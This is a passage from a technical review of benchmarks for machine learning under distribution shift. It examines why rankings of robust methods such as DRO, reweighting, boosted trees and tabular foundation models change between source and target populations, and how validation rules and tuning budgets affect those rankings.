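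Oracle validation can favour methods whose results depend heavily on their settings. Suppose the target accuracies of a method's 200 configurations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of them will be about $2.75\sigma$ above the average. If source and target accuracy have a correlation of $r$, the configuration with the best source accuracy will be only about $2.75r\sigma$ above it. Across all configurations in the Puerto Rican setting, $R^2$ is 0.191, so $r$ is about 0.44 and oracle validation adds roughly $1.5\sigma$. A method with a spread of 2 points would gain 3.1 points from switching from source to oracle validation, while one with a spread of 0.5 would gain 0.8. That difference is large enough to reverse the order of many pairs of methods in the table of results.

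High earners are rare in Puerto Rico, so choosing configurations by accuracy on Puerto Rican records favors those that predict few high incomes. This may also explain part of the gain there.

Oracle validation needs separate target records for choosing a configuration and for scoring it. If 200 configurations were equally good and any two disagreed on 10 per cent of cases, choosing and scoring the best one on the same 4,000 records would overstate its accuracy by about one percentage point. The overstatement would be larger for a method with more configurations.

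The tuning budget can matter under source validation as well. If validation accuracy has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across configurations, the best of logistic regression's 23 configurations is expected to be $1.9\sigma$ above the average, compared with $2.75\sigma$ for the best of 200. Logistic regression may lose little from its smaller budget, since its grid varies only one setting.

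A subtler imbalance affects methods built on a base model, because Liu and colleagues chose the base model's ten best configurations under ordinary training. A network size or learning rate that suits ordinary training may not suit DRO, which concentrates on the cases with the highest losses. The DRO methods might have ranked differently if the researchers had tuned the base model and the DRO settings together.

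### What earlier benchmarks found about model selection

Image classification researchers encountered this problem first. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a 2021 test suite for methods that train on several source domains and predict in an unseen one. They treated the rule for selecting a model as part of the method and compared three such rules: validation on held-out examples from the pooled sources, validation on a source domain left out of training, and oracle validation, which uses examples from the test domain.

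According to Liu and colleagues, DomainBed became influential because it found that carefully implemented and tuned ERM still outperformed the leading specialised methods on average. Earlier advantages for those methods could therefore have come from weaker tuning of the baseline. However, DomainBed's finding concerns averages over image datasets, so it cannot show how much tuning contributes to reversals between census targets.

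*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) covers a case between source and oracle validation, where researchers have target records but not their outcomes. The benchmark includes 51 shifts from four simulated and eight real datasets, including text, images, tables and biomedical signals. It tests 20 methods that adapt a conventional model to the target's features, and three deep-learning methods on some of the data.

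For the conventional methods, the study split source and target data at random five times, keeping 20 per cent for the final test. It then split each training portion five more times to choose the settings. To measure how the missing labels affect performance, it scored every candidate with rules that need no target outcomes and with one that uses them, and found a clear gap in performance between the two approaches.

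This gap is hard to close with label-free rules. *Importance weighting* calculates accuracy on source records, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. This works for an X-shift, but it still relies on the source's outcomes. In the two-region example, a pure Y|X-shift leaves the mix of people unchanged, so importance weighting would still put $f$ ahead by 1.6 points when $g$ is actually ahead by 1.4. *Prediction entropy* ranks models higher when they make confident predictions on the target, even if those predictions are wrong. *Circular validation* adapts a model to the target, predicts the missing outcomes, and then adapts back to check whether it can recover the source's known outcomes.

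Two choices in SKADA-Bench limit what we can conclude from its ranking of methods. Lalou and colleagues give each method the label-free tuning rule that produced the highest average target accuracy over all the real datasets. Choosing the rule this way uses target labels, so the results are slightly better than a user without labels should expect. They also test each method against an unadapted model using 10 to 60 results per dataset, one for each combination of shift and split. Different splits reuse many of the same records, so the results are not independent and the tests will tend to find too many significant differences.

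### Better source validation does not reliably help

If ordinary source validation fails because the target is unlike the source, it seems sensible to prefer configurations that perform consistently across several source domains. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested this idea with the learning method fixed, so that only the choice of settings could affect the result.

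In a preliminary study, Zaveri chose settings by a score that gives equal weight to the average and the minimum accuracy on left-out source domains. Compared with pooled validation under the same search procedure, the new score changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS, a set of images in four visual styles, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.03 to 0.83. On product reviews from four categories, it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, and the interval, from −0.65 to −0.05, excluded zero. The new score also required three times as many training runs per configuration. (Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average recall over the classes.)

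Zaveri then used two other image datasets to design a better rule. For each target, the rule keeps the 16 of 64 configurations with the best pooled validation accuracy. It then scores each of the 16 by its average accuracy on left-out source domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, and selects the one with the highest score. He fixed the rule before training or testing anything on two new datasets, TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from four camera locations) and SVIRO (simulated images of ten car interiors).

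Across the 14 new targets, the rule beat pooled validation five times and lost to it nine times. It gained 0.44 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.25 on SVIRO, for an average difference of +0.10 points when the two datasets have equal weight (interval −0.69 to 0.96). Weighting all 14 targets equally would reverse the sign, giving an average of about −0.05.

Results on individual targets are more relevant to rankings than the average. Changing the selection rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points at one camera location and lowered it by 4.3 points in one car. Those changes are larger than the differences between most methods in WhyShift, even though the learning method stayed the same. Zaveri trained each selected configuration with five seeds, matched between the two rules, and the new rule gave lower accuracy in that car with four of the five. He rightly warns that 14 targets and five seeds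 are not 70 independent observations, because repeating the training does not add targets.

Even when training stops can matter. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved 51 versions of the model during each of 540 training runs, covering five methods and three image benchmarks. The usual choice is the version with the best source accuracy. They instead chose, from all versions within half a point of that accuracy, the one with the best predicted probabilities on source data.

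This led to a different version in 264 runs. In 76 of those (29 per cent), target accuracy fell by at least one point, although the two versions were almost equally accurate on the source. Other runs improved, and in the 360 runs that the researchers had not used to develop the rule, average accuracy rose by 0.21 points (interval −0.06 to 0.50). Source accuracy was therefore not enough to choose between versions that often differed by more than a point on the target.

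They also prove that no rule based only on source data can always choose the best version. Suppose two versions give different predictions for some input $x$. One target could contain only cases with this $x$ where the first version is right, and another only cases where the second is right. As with source accuracy, the rule makes the same choice for both targets, so it is wrong for one of them. The proof allows any target, so a source-based rule may still work well when there is good reason to expect a particular kind of shift.

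### The robust objective or the base model

Since the DRO methods in the 2023 WhyShift tables train neural networks, a comparison of χ²-DRO with XGBoost combines two changes, a different base model and a robust objective. The neural network trained in the ordinary way makes it possible to separate them:

| Target | χ²-DRO's lead over XGBoost | From switching to a neural network | From adding χ²-DRO |
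|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, income | 1.5 | −2.8 | 4.3 |
| Hawaii, mobility | 7.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Bogotá, taxi | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Louisiana, health insurance | −9.2 | −3.7 | −5.5 |
| Oregon, accidents | −1.4 | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| New York 2017, health insurance | −7.4 | −1.1 | −6.3 |
| Older Californians, income | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

In Hawaii, most of DRO's apparent advantage comes from using a neural network. In Oregon, χ²-DRO does worse than ordinarily trained XGBoost but slightly better than the ordinarily trained network. The evidence for the robust objective is clearest in Puerto Rico, where χ²-DRO does better than XGBoost even though the plain network does worse, but the results for both the plain network and χ²-DRO vary a lot there.

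Group reweighting, which keeps XGBoost as its base model, stays within one point of plain XGBoost in all seven settings. DRO looks more volatile than reweighting in the results table, partly because the reweighting methods share XGBoost's strengths and weaknesses and the DRO methods do not.

This breakdown is incomplete because the tables contain no XGBoost model trained with χ²-DRO. Adding DRO to trees could have a larger or smaller effect than adding it to a neural network, or an effect of the opposite sign. Filling this gap would require running each robust objective with each base model.

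Namkoong describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. He and his colleagues related target performance to the model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the distance and radius that define the ambiguity set, the share of Y|X-shift, and whether validation used average or worst-case performance. They included a separate constant for each task and state so that easy targets would not make the methods used on them look good. Model class mattered most, with trees performing much better than the other classes, and the effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent between the income and health insurance tasks. In later versions of the WhyShift study, such as *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the base model and tuning also matter more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

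This is strong evidence that a researcher who wants higher accuracy on tabular data should look at the base model before the ambiguity set, but weaker evidence about what causes reversals. An advantage that trees have on every target is part of $\alpha_i$ and cannot change the ranking between targets. An ambiguity set that helps by three points on one task and hurts by three on another has an average effect of zero, but it could reorder many methods. The small average importance of the ambiguity set therefore does not rule it out as a cause of changing ranks, and the inconsistency that Namkoong found is a hint that its effect varies in this way.

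The choice of base model can also reverse rankings. With ordinary training and no robust objective, XGBoost beats the neural network by 3.7 points in Louisiana but loses to it by 5.2 points in Hawaii. The two comparisons also differ in task and source, so they don't isolate the effect of the target population.

### A design that would isolate the target

A benchmark that combines every learning objective with every base model can separate the rival explanations. For example, ordinary training, group reweighting and two versions of DRO, each with linear models, neural networks and boosted trees, would give 12 methods. Software now makes something like this feasible. Liu, first author on the WhyShift study, presents a package with 14 DRO formulations and nine base models, although not every combination is easy to train.

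Researchers should tune each method jointly with its base model, try the same number of configurations for every method, and choose among them with one source validation rule fixed in advance. They would then apply the chosen models unchanged to every target. Reporting oracle validation results separately would show how much of the ranking depends on the choice of settings.

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including tuning, on several independently drawn training samples. With ten samples, 50 configurations per method and three seeds for each selected configuration, the 12 methods would need about 6,400 training runs, less than a tenth of the number of configurations in the original WhyShift study. Testing the models on 50 states instead of two requires more predictions but no more training.

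More training samples and more test records reduce different errors, so extra seeds cannot remove the error due to a limited number of test records. Suppose the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of one point across training samples. Averaging over ten samples reduces their contribution to the standard error to 0.3 points, but a test set of 4,000 records may still contribute 0.5 points if the methods disagree on 10 per cent of them. The combined standard error is then about 0.6 points.

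To claim that two methods swap order between two given targets, a researcher should have an interval for their accuracy gap that lies above zero on one target and below zero on the other. Two overlapping rank ranges, or a clear lead on one target and an unclear result on the other, are not enough. Comparing many methods and targets requires wider intervals. If the standard error of each gap is known to be 0.6 points, a 90 per cent joint region for the ranking of 12 methods on one target chosen in advance can separate two methods whose measured accuracies differ by about 1.9 points. If the researcher instead picks the most striking of 50 targets after seeing the results, the gap has to be about 2.5 points.

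## Where rankings hold and where they break in other benchmarks

The WhyShift results suggest that the ranking of methods on one population poorly predicts their ranking on another. But in some of the best-known studies of image classifiers, which covered hundreds of models and several new test sets, the most accurate models on the source were also the most accurate on the target.

These studies make different kinds of comparisons. In some, researchers tested the same trained models on a new target, while in others they trained every method again on an unrelated task. Some studies compared models with similar accuracy, and others compared models many points apart, whose ranking is much less likely to change.

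### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each trained model's accuracy on held-out source data against its accuracy on a target, so only the test population changes between the axes.

The points lie close to a straight line after a *probit* transformation of both accuracies. The probit $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns accuracies of 50, 84 and 97.7 per cent into 0, 1 and 2, so it stretches the differences between very accurate models. The fitted relationship between source $P$ and target $Q$ is

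$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_Q)\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_P),$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each source-target pair. A model can lose a lot of accuracy and still be on the line. If $a=0$ and $b=0.7$, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on the source has 81.5 per cent on the target, and one with 95 per cent has 87.5. As long as $b$ is positive, models exactly on the line keep their order.

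The table gives some of the published fits. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from $R^2$, of the share of model pairs that reverse order. It assumes that the transformed accuracies are bivariate normal, which makes the share $\arccos(\sqrt{R^2})/\pi$. For two unrelated rankings it would be 50 per cent.

| Source and target | Models | $R^2$ | Implied reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) to a new test set built the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 | 2% |
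| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photographs with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 8% |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 | 11% |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 24% |

On CIFAR-10, the line relating source and target accuracy stayed the same when Miller and colleagues changed a model's settings, stopped training early or used as little as 1 per cent of the training data. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as neural networks, so the choice of base model affected target accuracy only through source accuracy. In WhyShift, however, tree-based methods and neural networks often swapped ranks.

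Miller and colleagues include the wildlife data among their precise trends, although the fit is loose for models trained from scratch. Pre-trained models follow a different line, so a pre-trained model and one trained from scratch can have the same source accuracy but different target accuracy.

### Close competitors

A high $R^2$ across a thousand models is weak evidence of how the best few rank. With an $R^2$ of 0.995, deviations from the line make up 0.5 per cent of the variance, and about 2 per cent of pairs of models change order. In a group of close competitors whose accuracies spread a tenth as much along the line, the variance due to the line is a hundredth as large, but the deviations stay the same size. $R^2$ within this group is therefore only 0.67, and about one pair in five changes order.

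The ranking of the leading ImageNet models changes little on new test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) ranks models on the original test images and on a newly collected set by top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. Of the 13 best models, nine moved by one place and the other four kept their places. Eight of the nine form four pairs that swapped. The published accuracies within each pair differed by at most 0.1 points on the original images and at most 0.2 on the new ones. The new accuracies have confidence intervals of about ±0.4 points, so some of the swaps could be due to chance. Choosing the wrong model from one of these pairs would also reduce accuracy very little.

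### Why the line appears and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of a shift. Two outcomes, $Y=1$ and $Y=-1$, are equally common. The $d$ features follow a normal distribution centred on $\mu Y$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In the target, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\theta^\top X$ then has

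$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier, so only the last term can change their order. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any classifier chosen independently of it, so the last term is typically about $\beta/(\gamma\sigma\sqrt d)$.

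If $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$ is 0.5, that comes to 0.0016 with 100,000 features and 0.17 with nine. For a classifier with about 80 per cent accuracy, 0.17 on the probit scale is nearly 5 percentage points. Two similar classifiers would deviate by similar amounts, so their ranking may not change, and census data do not follow this model. Still, the model gives one reason to expect less stable rankings with nine features than with the thousands of pixel values in a photograph.

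The result also requires the shift to have no particular connection to what the models rely on, and the noise to keep the same shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second requirement by adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was independent across pixels and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

The clearest exception in their study is Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the source hospitals ranged from about 50 to 95 per cent at the new one. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the variation. This may be partly because images from the same slide or hospital are so similar that the test set contains less independent information than its size suggests. In a simulation with many near-copies of CIFAR-10 images,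 shrinking the effective test set increased the variation in target accuracy much more than shrinking the effective training set did.

On the same data, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher source accuracy could go with lower target accuracy. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pre-trained networks with ten random seeds for one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every pre-trained network, more training raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy. The pattern was clearer among 24,000 more models trained with a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

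The source and target are fixed in this experiment, and most of the variation comes from training choices within one method. The results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing a configuration by source accuracy than for a change in the ranking of different methods. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, where they compared ordinary training with methods such as class balancing. On two of these datasets, one of scientific papers and one of bird photographs, the trade-off appeared between methods as well as within them.

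They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models those studies included. The inverse pattern disappeared when they plotted only the models trained for ten epochs and pooled all the pre-trained networks. Any study that first discards models with lower source accuracy can miss the pattern too, because the discarded models may be the best on the target.

Source and target performance can be inversely related when a feature helps in the source but misleads in the target. Suppose the background of a photograph matches the object in 95 per cent of source images but only 30 per cent of target images, while a model that relies on shape is right 85 per cent of the time in both. The more a model relies on the background rather than shape, the better it does on the source and the worse on the target. Teney and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. *Accuracy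 on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

### Training again on a different dataset

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed the whole task in *ImageNot* to test whether network designs developed for ImageNet would have looked equally good on another dataset. ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like the version of ImageNet it imitates, but shares no classes with it. Its labels are much noisier because a program matched images from a large web collection to classes by their captions, without human checks.

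Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers, from scratch on ImageNot. They tuned the same few settings for every design and gave each the same budget. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over AlexNet was also similar, although accuracies fell from 57–85 per cent on ImageNet to about 40–60 per cent on ImageNot.

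If the order on ImageNot were random, the chance of it exactly matching the ImageNet order would be 1 in 362,880. But Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that represented notable advances, and neighbouring designs are on average 3.5 points apart on ImageNet and about 2.5 on ImageNot. Their result is good evidence that a decade of large improvements did not depend on one dataset, but it does not show whether two methods half a point apart would keep their order.

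*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet rankings are largely consistent whether researchers score a model on its first guess alone, score it on its first five guesses, or accept several correct labels per image.

Rankings transfer less reliably to other datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who also trained from scratch and found that accuracy on smaller, older datasets correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy, but the rankings did not replicate cleanly. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) relates accuracy on several practical image tasks to accuracy on ImageNet. On most of them the slope is below 0.05, so a gain of ten points on ImageNet goes with a gain of less than half a point. The two exceptions are camera-trap photographs (0.11) and protein images (0.29). At a slope of 0.05, the typical gap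 of 3.5 points between neighbouring designs would shrink to less than 0.2, and small differences in how well each design suits the task could easily reverse it.

### Leading methods under different kinds of shift

The methods in these image studies are mostly ordinary ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, compared ERM with 15 methods designed for distribution shift, on seven image datasets. They sorted the datasets by two kinds of shift. In a *diversity shift*, some features $z$ occur in only one of the two populations, such as a drawing style that is missing from the source. In a *correlation shift*, features occur in both populations but have a different relationship to the outcome. With $p$ for the source and $q$ for the target, the two measures are

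$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz,$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains the features found in one population only and $\mathcal T$ those found in both. Suppose half the images in each population are red and half are green. If 90 per cent of red images and 10 per cent of green ones belong to the first class in the source, and the reverse is true in the target, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.8.

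The two measures resemble X-shift and Y|X-shift, but neither includes changes in the frequency of features found in both populations. For example, the artificial age shift in WhyShift has younger and older people in both populations, so it would have no diversity shift by age.

Four of the seven datasets have mainly diversity shift, and the other three have mainly correlation shift. On each dataset, Ye and colleagues gave a method +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it was below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the total score and average accuracy for some of the methods.

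| Method | Diversity: score | Diversity: accuracy | Correlation: score | Correlation: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 61.4% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 68.5% |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4% | −2 | 62.0% |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 73.0% |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 71.7% |
| Group DRO | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 63.7% |

No method scores higher than ERM under both kinds of shift. When all 16 methods are ranked by average accuracy, their rankings on the two groups of datasets have a correlation of only 0.29. This dependence on the kind of shift may help explain why *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found ERM so hard to beat. Ye and colleagues also mention a concurrent study of spurious correlations, scarce data and unseen data, whose findings mostly agree with theirs.

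The scores exaggerate how clear the pattern is. ERM's published standard error on one dataset is 0.0, so a lead of 0.1 points is enough to score +1. MMD ties for the highest score under diversity shift, but its average accuracy is lower than ERM's because it is 4.3 points behind on one dataset of wildlife photographs. Under correlation shift, the large leads come almost entirely from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label flips in the target. IRM's accuracy on it is 60.2 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for ERM. On the other two datasets, no method beats ERM by more than 2.2 points.

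The method for choosing configurations also changed with the kind of shift. Ye and colleagues used source validation on three of the four diversity datasets and oracle validation on two of the three correlation datasets. For the remaining dataset in each group, they used validation data from outside the source. Varying the method was reasonable, because source validation favours models that rely on misleading correlations. But the datasets and the selection rule changed too, so the results don't show that the kind of shift alone caused the reversals.

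*RLSbench* (2023) tests how changes in the outcome shares affect domain adaptation methods, which train on labelled source records and unlabelled target records. Popular methods of this kind often beat a classifier trained only on the source when the outcome shares are the same in both populations, but they tend to do worse than that classifier when the shares differ severely. Unlike the models in Miller and colleagues' study, the adapted models change with the target, because the target records are part of their training data.

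The reversal is partly avoidable. *RLSbench* adds two corrections to existing methods. The first balances the classes in the source data and, using predicted labels, in the target data. The second reweights the final classifier by an estimate of each class's share of the target. With these corrections, several adaptation methods did significantly better than the source-only classifier. Two methods designed for this kind of shift often failed to beat that classifier. A ranking of adaptation methods therefore depends on both the target and whether the benchmark includes such corrections.

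### TableShift and its pooled correlation

For tabular data, the most prominent evidence that rankings are stable comes from TableShift. Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy over 15 tasks and 19 types of model. They also conclude that no model consistently beats the baselines, a plain neural network and three kinds of boosted trees.

The correlation pools all the tasks, so it reflects how hard they are as well as how good the methods are. Suppose method A has an accuracy of 90 per cent on the source of an easy task and 84 on its target, while method B has 88 and 86. On a hard task, A has 70 on the source and 60 on the target, while B has 68 and 62. The pooled correlation is 0.98, although the methods swap order between source and target in both tasks.

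Gardner and colleagues explain 99.3 per cent of the variance in target accuracy with two predictors, source accuracy and the change in outcome shares. The change in outcome shares helps to predict how far accuracy will fall on a new task, but it is the same for every method on that task, so it cannot help to predict the methods' order. The remaining 0.7 per cent of the variance may affect that order. If target accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points across all tasks and methods, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which is enough to reorder methods with similar accuracy.

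TableShift has one shift per task, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which populations the researchers chose. Its income task resembles ACS Income, with a threshold of 56,000 dollars and a shift between regions, but the tuned baseline loses only 1.25 points, compared with the 10.3 points XGBoost lost between California and Puerto Rico. The largest drop among the other tasks is 34.5 points, for predicting students' answers at unfamiliar schools. One would first need the correlation between methods within each task to tell whether rankings are stable in TableShift.

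Gardner and colleagues also find that methods for domain robustness can reduce the drop in accuracy from source to target, but with lower source accuracy. A smaller drop does not necessarily improve a method's rank on the target. For example, a method that falls from 76 to 71 per cent has a smaller drop than one that falls from 80 to 72, but it still ranks lower on the target.

### Tabular foundation models

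TabPFN is the best-known *tabular foundation model*, a neural network pre-trained on a large collection of tables, many of them synthetic, so that it needs no further training for a new task. These models have changed which methods lead on ordinary tabular benchmarks, so older rankings of trees and neural networks leave out some strong methods.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: voter turnout, children's blood lead levels and the repayment of home-equity loans. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. ROC-AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 from source to target. Loza and colleagues conclude that models that do better on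 the source tend to do better on the target, but they don't report a correlation coefficient. Gardner and colleagues found the same tendency for older methods.

Loza and colleagues' loan results do not fit this conclusion well. The models' source scores lie between 0.70 and 0.74, and the two versions of the TabICL model have the best target scores despite middling source scores. Elsewhere, they write that TabPFN models led on both source and target in all three tasks, which contradicts the loan target scores.

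The source test set for loans has only 278 records. If the two outcomes were equally common, a score of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.03, almost as large as the range of source scores. The models share test records, so the differences between their scores are somewhat more precise, but much of their source ranking could still be due to chance.

Loza and colleagues attribute the weak loan results of another model, Mitra, to its sensitivity to label shift. Strict label shift cannot fully explain them, because it changes only the share of each outcome. A fixed model's ROC-AUC depends on the distribution of features within each outcome, $P(X|Y)$, and not on those shares, so the loan populations must also differ in $P(X|Y)$. Mitra has a separate disadvantage on the lead and voting tasks because it accepts at most 10,000 training records, and the tasks have 11,807 and 37,548.

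*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a much broader benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets and 11 methods, three of which are foundation models. It splits each dataset into training and test records in one of three ways. A random split suits tasks like finding fraud among past transactions. A temporal split tests on later records, so it is better suited to catching fraud in new transactions. A grouped split tests on entities absent from training, such as a new hospital.

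Foundation models did best on random splits and on datasets with up to 10,000 training records, while tuned trees and conventional neural networks did better on temporal and grouped splits. Much of this reversal comes from dataset size rather than distribution shift. Of the temporal datasets, 57 per cent have more than 100,000 training records, compared with 8 per cent of the others. When the researchers predicted the rank of the best foundation model from several properties at once, only size above 100,000 records and grouped splits made a significant difference.

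Missing results also affected the comparison on large datasets, because the researchers did not run two of the foundation models on these datasets and gave both the score of an untuned random forest instead. But the two foundation models they did run, one of which they added for this analysis, also fell far behind.

Each BeyondArena dataset has a different task, but one experiment comes closer to changing only the population. On two grouped datasets, the researchers replaced the grouped split with a random one. Kendall's tau between the rankings under the two splits was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, so about 25 and 20 per cent of method pairs changed order. The new split also changed the training records, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target population.

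A preprocessing choice had an effect of similar size. In some grouped datasets, a column such as a hospital number identifies the group, and each record within a group has its own outcome. BeyondArena removes this column. When it was left in, the new ranking had a tau of 0.43 with the original, so about 28 per cent of pairs changed order, and one version of TabPFN improved substantially. The worse performance of foundation models on grouped data may therefore depend partly on how the benchmark prepares the data.

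Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models, and some of them created models in the comparison. This is a reason for caution about the results that favour foundation models, but less so about the finding that older methods win on large and grouped data. The foundation models were ahead or level on about 70 per cent of the datasets, but the most frequent single winner, a version of TabICL, came clearly first on only 19 per cent.

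### Can stable outcomes and large quality gaps explain the difference?

One way to reconcile these results is to say that rankings hold when $P(Y|X)$ is stable and the methods differ widely in quality. The second condition has the better support. Suppose methods' general quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\alpha$, and each method's extra advantage or disadvantage on a target has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\gamma$. Leaving aside chance error, the correlation between their scores on two targets is

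$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\gamma^2}.$$

Suppose a shift is equally disruptive in two cases, with $\sigma_\gamma$ equal to 1 point in both. If $\sigma_\alpha$ is 10 points, the correlation is 0.99 and fewer than 5 per cent of pairs reverse. If $\sigma_\alpha$ is 1 point, the correlation is 0.5 and a third of pairs reverse.

This explains much of the contrast between the studies. Salaudeen and Hardt's designs span 28 points of accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the 21 tuned methods in WhyShift's taxi setting span only 3.1 points of source accuracy. It also explains how the ImageNet ranking can be almost perfectly stable overall while most of the top designs change places.

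On Camelyon17, however, large differences in model quality are not enough to keep rankings stable. Models with the same source accuracy differed by up to 45 points in target accuracy, so source accuracy was a poor guide to performance at the new hospital.

A stable $P(Y|X)$ is a less reliable guide. In WhyShift, the two settings with the smallest Y|X shares had rank correlations of about 0.9, but those are only two settings. In Miller and colleagues' model of a shift, $P(Y|X)$ can change without changing the ranking. For example, with $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, a case that had a 90 per cent chance of one outcome in the source has an 82 per cent chance of it in the target. Every linear classifier that was better than guessing becomes less accurate, but each case keeps the same more likely outcome, and the ranking does not change.

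Rankings can also change when $P(Y|X)$ is stable, as they did under the X-shift in the two-region example. Teney and colleagues classify the shifts in their study as X-shifts. In Camelyon17, the hospitals differ largely in how they stain and photograph tissue, which does not affect whether a sample contains a tumour.

Whether $P(Y|X)$ changes depends on what counts as $X$. If $X$ is the complete image, the correct label may be the same at every hospital. But the link between colour and tumours differs between hospitals, so $P(Y|X)$ changes if $X$ is the colour feature a network has learned to use. In census data, the recorded features leave out so much that $P(Y|X)$ can change for any model that uses them.

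WhyShift's single-source results could show whether quality gaps between methods or Y|X-shift matters more to how well rankings hold. For each target, a researcher would calculate Kendall's tau between the source and target rankings, once for all the methods and once for only the five best on the source. If quality gaps matter most, tau should be clearly lower for the top five than for all the methods on nearly every target. If Y|X-shift matters most, tau should fall in both groups as the Y|X share rises.

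## What it would take for one robust method to be generally best

"Generally best" can mean at least four things. A method might have the highest score on every target, the highest mean score, the highest score on its worst target, or the smallest worst-case regret. Three methods and three targets, with scores given as percentage accuracy, are enough to distinguish these meanings.

| Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Mean | Worst target | Largest regret |
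|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 58 | 76 | 58 | 8 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 66 | 70 | 66 | 16 |
| C | 84 | 76 | 62 | 74 | 62 | 6 |

A has the highest mean, B has the best score on its worst target, and C has the smallest maximum regret because it is never more than 6 points behind the leading method on any target. No method leads on all three targets, and C does not lead on any.

A method that was best on every target would also win on the other three measures, but a method can win on one of those without winning on any other. Which method has the highest mean also depends on how the targets are weighted. If targets 1 and 2 count equally, A has the highest weighted mean when target 3 carries less than 56 per cent of the total weight, C when it carries between 56 and 67 per cent, and B when it carries more.

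### Worst score or worst regret

DRO aims for the smallest worst-case loss, which is closest to what B achieves. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue that this can be the wrong goal when some targets are so much noisier than others that even the best model has a high loss on them. They propose minimising the largest regret instead. They measure regret against the best model in a fixed class rather than the best method in a benchmark, so adding a method to the benchmark does not change the regret.

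In their example, a model predicts a single number. In one target the number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, steady target | Loss, noisy target | Worst loss | Largest regret |
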